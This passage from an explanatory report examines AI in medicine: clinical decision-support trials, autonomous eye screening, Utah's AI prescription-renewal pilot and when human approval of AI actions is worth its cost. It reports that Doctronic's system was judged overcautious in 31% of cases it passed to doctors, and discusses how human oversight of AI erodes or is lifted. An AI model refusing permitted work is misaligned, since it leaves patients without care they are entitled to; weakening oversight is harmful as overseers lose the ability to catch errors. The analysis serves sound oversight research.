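Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no outcome data. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

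*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether fewer documented errors would lead to fewer treatment failures. The trial included 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but it was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. Experts rated the AI group's diagnoses, notes and treatment plans as better.

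Experts in the trial also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and how clinicians responded to them. They judged 918 alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. The bigger problem here seems to have been that clinicians didn't act on good advice, whereas in the trials with flawed advice they followed a model too readily. Unlike the first study, this trial added no incentives to use the tool.

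### Eye screening without a clinician

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Regular screening prevents most of the vision loss, but many patients never see an eye specialist. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first AI system that could make a diagnostic judgement without a clinician interpreting the images. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes in a primary care office. The software rejects photographs it can't use, and otherwise reports either that the patient needs a specialist or that she should come back for routine screening. The system is for adults with diabetes who have no known retinopathy.

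In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested diagnostic software for the FDA in primary care offices. Some of them worked for the software's maker. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that, among 900 patients, the software detected disease in 87.2% of those who had it, correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not, and could grade the images of 96.1%.

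If 1,000 patients used the software and 100 had the disease, it would miss about 13 of those 100 and refer about 84 healthy people. A specialist would examine everyone referred and correct the mistaken referrals, but nobody would examine the 13 until their next screening or until their sight got worse. The lack of a clinician therefore matters mostly when the software gives a negative result.

*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the maker accepts contractual liability for the software's results and says more than 1,000 clinics have it. The main benefit so far is that more people get screened. In a randomised trial among young people with diabetes, an autonomous system raised the screening completion rate to 100%.

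Accuracy in everyday use has been less consistent. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a test of IDx-DR on images from a Dutch diabetes programme. The software found 91% of patients who needed referral under one grading standard but 68% under another, so even for a photograph of an eye, the right answer depends partly on which standard the experts use. It found fewer than two-thirds of the patients whose sight was in danger.

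*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that a different product had trouble in public clinics in India. The paper's figures imply that the software found only 9 of 34 eyes with macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that can damage sight. The software also graded 46 of the 50 eyes whose photographs human graders considered too poor to judge. Many of those eyes had cataracts. A narrow system is safer if it can recognise inputs it shouldn't judge, but this software usually failed to do so with poor photographs.

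Companies continue to develop such systems. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three pivotal studies, with more than 1,200 patients, of a newer system. These studies make it easier to compare products, but hospitals still need to know how a product performs with their own cameras and patients.

### What the successes share

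The Swedish and American systems have four things in common. Each takes a fixed kind of input, a mammogram or a photograph of the retina. Biopsies or expert graders can establish whether the answer was right. Researchers tested the systems in the setting where people would use them. They are also hard to repurpose, since a doctor can't ask a mammography program about a dose. AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy shares these features. In a trial with 685 patients, it raised the share in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%.

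AI Consult has some of these features despite its broad subject. It reads set fields in the record and comments only on the current visit, so it leaves less room for stray questions than a chatbot does. It also had two trials in working clinics. But it lacks an easily measured answer. Agweyu and colleagues point out that no single-disease measure captures the value of such a tool, and that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as deaths could require more than 100,000 patients.

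These features were drawn from successes, so they also need to be tested against a failure. The first Epic sepsis model had a narrow task, because it produced one score for one condition, and little autonomy, because staff decided what to do about each alert. It still missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in the large independent validation. Nothing suggests that repurposing was to blame, but hundreds of hospitals had deployed the model before anyone evaluated it independently. Its input was less uniform than a mammogram, since it depended on which measurements staff at each hospital took and when. It was also harder to establish whether a patient had the condition, because experts define sepsis in several ways.

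The case of the sepsis model suggests that narrowness is valuable mainly because it makes a good test possible, but someone still has to do the test. A narrow task also does not fully prevent misuse, as happened when clinicians used the INFLUENCE calculator to choose initial breast cancer treatment.

### One error across a whole population

A narrow system can also make the same mistake about everyone it assesses. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted medical spending and treated high spending as a sign of serious illness. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, ranking patients by illness instead raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm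 did its narrow task accurately, but its designers had chosen the wrong thing to predict. A doctor who saw one patient's score at a time had little chance of noticing the problem.

Repeated screening may also protect patients less than it seems. Suppose a program misses 13% of people with eye disease each year. If its misses were independent, it would miss fewer than 2% of them two years in a row. If it always misses the same kind of damage, and that damage looks the same a year later, it could miss all 13% again. Human readers share blind spots too, but a second reader with different training will probably catch some of what the first missed.

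One advantage of uniform errors is that a single update can correct them everywhere once an audit has found the cause, whereas a thousand doctors with the same bad habit would each need to change it.

### Which limit does more for safety

Limiting a system to a narrow task reduces risk without depending on anyone's attention. A program that can only grade photographs of the retina will do only that however busy the clinic is, and its error rate can be measured before it is used on patients. A human reviewer may catch fewer errors as she gets tired or learns to trust the system. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* also describes a Spanish study of more than 42,000 patients that offers some support for narrow tasks. An AI tool made general practitioners better at detecting retinopathy. Used without them, it cut clinicians' workload more than fourfold and missed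 no sight-threatening cases. For that task, the doctor's approval seems to have added little protection against the most serious errors.

Defenders of low autonomy can reply that a narrow task may still be dangerous. A pump that measures blood sugar and delivers insulin has a narrow task, but one wrong dose can kill, which is why the FDA's risk grid considers consequences as well as autonomy. A narrow system also can't help with problems outside its task. Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, credits AI Consult with prompting her to check an infant's heart (Michigan Public, 2026). She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. An eye-screening program would not have prompted that check. A hospital that wants help with whatever problem a patient brings can't make the task narrow, so it has to rely more on a person to make the decisions.

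The effect of narrowness is also hard to separate from the effect of the evidence that regulators demand. IDx-DR, an autonomous eye-screening system, needed a pivotal trial partly because no clinician would check its results, while much advisory software reaches hospitals without such a trial. Autonomous eye screening may look good because it was tested properly. If regulators required equally demanding trials of advisory tools, some of the apparent advantage of narrow systems might disappear.

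Comparing MASAI with the Penda trials can't show whether narrow tasks or low autonomy reduces risk more, because the trials differ in their patients, staff, diseases and outcomes. A better study would vary the task and the autonomy separately within one set of clinics. For patients with diabetes, one group of clinics could use a program that screens their eyes and makes referrals by itself, and a second could have a doctor approve each of the program's referrals. A third could use a general model that advises the doctor on any part of the patient's care. Letting a general model change treatment by itself would probably be too dangerous, but researchers could run it with its output hidden, as Penda did for its control group, and record what it would have done.

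The researchers would then count harm across all of the patients' care, including illnesses that the eye program never looks for. If replacing the general model with the narrow program prevented more harm than requiring the doctor's approval, narrowness would be the more useful limit for these patients. The result might be different for insulin doses.

EDITH, a breast cancer screening trial that started in England in November 2026, will make part of this comparison. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). ISRCTN's trial registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, says the trial compares a group with two human readers, a group with AI in place of the second reader, and a group with AI that sorts the mammograms. The University of Warwick's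 *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) explains that the AI replacing the second reader looks for cancers after an expert has read the images, while the AI sorting the mammograms examines them beforehand. The task is the same in all three groups, so EDITH can show how much the division of work between people and software matters when the task is narrow. It has no group with a broader system, so it can't show how much of the safety comes from keeping the task narrow.

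## What low autonomy costs, and why limits are lifted

When a hospital keeps its AI assistant in a supporting role, doctors spend more time on tasks and patients wait longer. Premise F is that the limit is worth the extra time and waiting, so the hospital keeps it. Giving up the limit may be a mistake or a sensible choice, and it helps to know whether anyone decided to give it up.

When doctors gradually stop reading drafts, the assistant gains autonomy without anyone choosing to grant it. In a deliberate increase, a safety committee might let the assistant order repeat blood-sugar tests without a doctor's approval, and record which tests are covered, what evidence supports the change, and who can withdraw the permission. A change of default, like Anthropic's switch to auto mode, can be deliberate for the company but unintended for a customer who didn't notice it.

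### The debate about tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned about superhuman AI, for neglecting AI that reports and doesn't act. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can. The driver still decides where to turn. His argument runs roughly as follows:

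1. An AI agent works out which action would best achieve a goal, then carries it out.
2. Developers can replace the second part with a report on the best action, its likely results and the alternatives.
3. A person who reads the report can reject a bad plan before anything happens.
4. People can therefore use a very capable system without the danger of letting it act.

*Tools versus agents* illustrates this with a system that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, killing everyone or curing all diseases. An agent might carry out the first, whereas a tool would list both and its user would presumably choose the second.

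In 2016 the essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose out to agents:

1. A person who must approve and carry out every action makes a system slower and more expensive.
2. An agent can learn from the results of its actions and choose what to try next, so it becomes more capable than a tool.
3. Agents will therefore be worth more money.
4. Organisations that compete with each other will adopt agents, even if they agree that tools are safer.

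More coding agents now use automatic review, and teams complete more work with it, which supports much of the economic argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on a website that campaigns against building superhuman AI, says that companies build agents because their users want them.

The claim about ability is harder to judge. Developers do train agents by trial and error, as Gwern expected, but the language models inside them got much of their ability from predicting text, which involves no action. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or run commands as an agent. This supports Karnofsky's second step, since advice can be separated from action. It also makes the limit easy to lift, because an organisation that wants an agent only has to give the model a login and change a setting.

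Karnofsky's third step, which assumes that people will recognise a bad plan when they read it, has held up least well. Few real mistakes are as obvious as a plan to kill everyone, and the primary care doctors who reviewed drafted messages missed two-thirds of those that contained errors.

### When a person makes the result worse

Requiring a person's approval does not always improve the decision, which makes its drawbacks harder to accept. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The 2024 trial with 50 physicians fits this pattern, since GPT-4 alone scored far above physicians who could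 consult it.

In the 2026 study by Chanda and colleagues, the model alone made fewer errors than the physicians who used it. In the randomised trial with real patients at Penda's clinics, clinicians often failed to act on good advice, though the trial didn't show that following more of it would have made patients healthier.

Most comparisons in which AI beats doctors use written cases, which leave out much of a doctor's work. The writer of the case has already talked to the patient, decided which facts matter and listed the test results. The case also ends with the answer, so nobody finds out whether the patient took the drug or came back worse.

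Missing facts matter a great deal when a doctor renews a prescription. A *Policy Memorandum* (2026) by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists facts that patients may not volunteer and pharmacy records won't show, such as declining kidney function, a recent pregnancy, or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone who takes antidepressants. A model could score 100% on test cases that include these facts and still renew the wrong drug for a patient who doesn't mention them.

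### Utah's prescription programme

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot that could formally lift the limit for this task. An AI system made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, most of them for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. It can extend an existing prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the process:

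1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription.
3. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in her health.
4. If the renewal fits clinical guidelines, the system sends it to her pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, a doctor takes over. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

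The system's autonomy is supposed to rise in stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor approves each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, doctors review every renewal afterwards. From then on they check 5–10% each month. The state can end the pilot at any time.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the results of the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. Of every 100 renewals it recommended, the first doctor approved 91 and wanted more information about nine. The approval requirement therefore delayed about six renewals that a second doctor considered appropriate as they stood, and about three that both doctors doubted.

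Doctors also thought the system was too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state welcomed this caution and wrote, about reducing it, "we aren't rushing to see that happen".

These figures are weak evidence that the system is ready to work alone. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review. The reviewers also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, a reviewer could agree with its decision and both could be wrong. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to Utah's medical board that agreement rates alone don't establish safety. Before the state lets the system act without a doctor's prior approval, the College wants independent,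 peer-reviewed evidence on how often it misses important problems or wrongly approves or refuses renewals.

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most of the measurements for later stages.

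### The dispute over the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the programme immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor adjusts doses and looks for side effects, and that patients who skip this step can stay on outdated treatment for years. The state refused the next day. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and promised that the system would have to show consistent safety before moving to the next stage.

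The board and the policy office disagree partly about what to compare Doctronic with. The board described a careful reassessment by a doctor. According to the policy office's memorandum, renewals often come from a covering clinician working through a queue with little individual review, or from a pharmacist issuing an emergency refill based on the dispensing history. Requiring Doctronic to obtain every patient's full medical record would hold it to a standard that several existing ways of renewing a prescription don't meet. But the office concedes that a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face, and that a missing record matters most in long-term illness.

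The office chose a compromise in which Doctronic must encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, but may still serve those who decline. It also proposed tighter limits for some drugs. Doctronic would drop flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and patients on certain blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days.

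Seven months into the pilot, doctors were still approving every renewal, but Utah then approved a system with a wider role. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that can prescribe acne creams to adults who have never used them. A doctor approves the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance. For the next 500 patients, the app prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews the results daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. The app doesn't treat severe acne or offer oral drugs, and it can choose only from treatments approved beforehand.

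A written agreement covers each system, so this is not role creep in the strict sense, but Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, still sees a risk of it. According to TechTarget, she warned that vendors may make large changes to a tool after adoption with less scrutiny than it got at first. Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that they hope to add injectable drugs later, and that they can "tune the system" to approve more requests. A system tuned that way would pass fewer cases to doctors, and probably fewer of the dangerous ones.

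The pilots' status under federal law is also uncertain. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own rules and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal requirements.

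### Comparing the cost with the harm avoided

Low autonomy takes up reviewers' time and makes patients wait, and some patients never get care. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello writes that many patients struggle to reach or afford a doctor for a renewal, and that doctors who handle requests by email aren't paid for it. Utah's policy office cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in the state have no primary care provider.

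The office also cites an estimate that missed medication is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the US. Faster renewals could prevent only some of these deaths. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, a share that includes people who can't afford the drug.

Suppose an AI system recommends 10,000 prescription renewals a year, 50 of them wrong, and doctors who review them all catch 30 of the errors. At three minutes each, the reviews take 500 hours, enough time for 1,500 appointments of 20 minutes. If each appointment would have prevented an average of 0.2 days of illness, the reviews lead to 300 more days of illness. If patients also have to wait for approval, and 100 of them run out of medicine and lose a day each, the total rises to 400 days. Requiring approval then reduces illness overall only if the 30 errors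 would have caused more than 400 days of it.

Doctors could instead review each renewal a day after the system issues it. Patients wouldn't have to wait, so the loss would be 300 days, but each error could do harm for a day. The table gives the days of illness that each kind of review prevents, minus the days lost to it, if all the renewals were for one type of drug.

| Effect of a wrong renewal | Illness per error | Approval in advance | Review a day later |
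|---|---|---|---|
| A cream irritates the skin until the patient stops using it | 3 days | −310 | −240 |
| A tablet causes dizziness until the next check-up | 30 days | +500 | +570 |
| The first dose causes a serious injury | 60 days | +1,400 | −300 |

For the cream, both kinds of review do more harm than good. For the tablet, the harm builds up slowly and stops when the patient stops taking it, so a review the next day is slightly better than approval in advance. For the drug that injures with its first dose, a later review can't prevent the injury, so only approval in advance is worthwhile.

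The answer also depends on how many errors doctors catch. If they caught only 5 of the 50, approval in advance would lose 100 days even for the most dangerous drug. The clinic would then do better to improve the review or take the drug off the list, as Utah's policy office proposed for flecainide, than to let the system prescribe it unsupervised.

### Reasons to keep an expensive limit

A calculation like this leaves out who is responsible for a mistake. Normally, it's the doctor who signs the prescription. Under the Doctronic agreement, Utah's licensing division won't take action against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. Injured patients can still sue the company, but its terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The policy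 office proposed removing the disclaimer and lifting the cap for the pilot's renewals. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but Mello explains in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet settled whether an AI company is responsible in the way a doctor is.

Doctors may lose skills they no longer use, as the endoscopists apparently did after a period with AI assistance. With renewals, they would also lose contact with patients. The American College of Physicians points out that a refill request can reveal that a patient is getting worse. A doctor who never sees the request can't follow up on it, and the missed opportunity wouldn't show up in a comparison of approval decisions.

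The strongest reason for caution is that a short trial can't rule out rare failures. Suppose none of the first 250 patients comes to serious harm. The true rate could still be 1.2%, because at that rate 250 patients in a row would go unharmed about 5% of the time (0.988²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 1,250 unharmed patients, it could still be about 0.24%, or one in 400. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 unharmed patients. Doctors also make rare mistakes, but a fault in one widely used system can affect every patient with the same unusual combination of drugs.

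But an organisation that refuses more autonomy until it has ruled out every unknown failure will never grant any, and delay will continue to harm patients. It should decide how much evidence is enough based on how severe the worst plausible error would be.

### How a system could earn more autonomy

Suppose the hospital is considering letting its assistant order repeat blood-sugar tests without approval. It should first find out what approval prevents, by counting the orders doctors refuse and by planting some wrong orders to see whether doctors catch them. If doctors stop most of the planted errors but find very few real ones, approval adds little. If they find few real errors but also miss the planted ones, the hospital can learn almost nothing about the assistant from its record of refusals.

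Independent reviewers should then check a sample of orders against the patients' full records, including facts the assistant never collected. The hospital should set the pass mark before it sees the results. Utah's agreement with Doctronic lists measures such as the rate of agreement with physicians, but it sets no figure that the system must reach. Without a required figure, officials who want the pilot to succeed can decide afterwards that 91% is good enough, and critics can disagree.

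An unnecessary blood-sugar test does little harm, so a few thousand orders might be enough. For insulin doses, the hospital would need far more, and another check that could stop a wrong dose before the patient receives it. The permission should cover only the tests and model version the hospital evaluated, and a named person should be responsible for the orders.

The hospital also has to be able to take the permission back. It could decide in advance to require approval again if, say, more than 1% of sampled orders are for the wrong patient. That rule is useful only if enough doctors are available to resume approving orders. A clinic that has used the saved time to book more appointments may be unable to restore approval without cancelling them.
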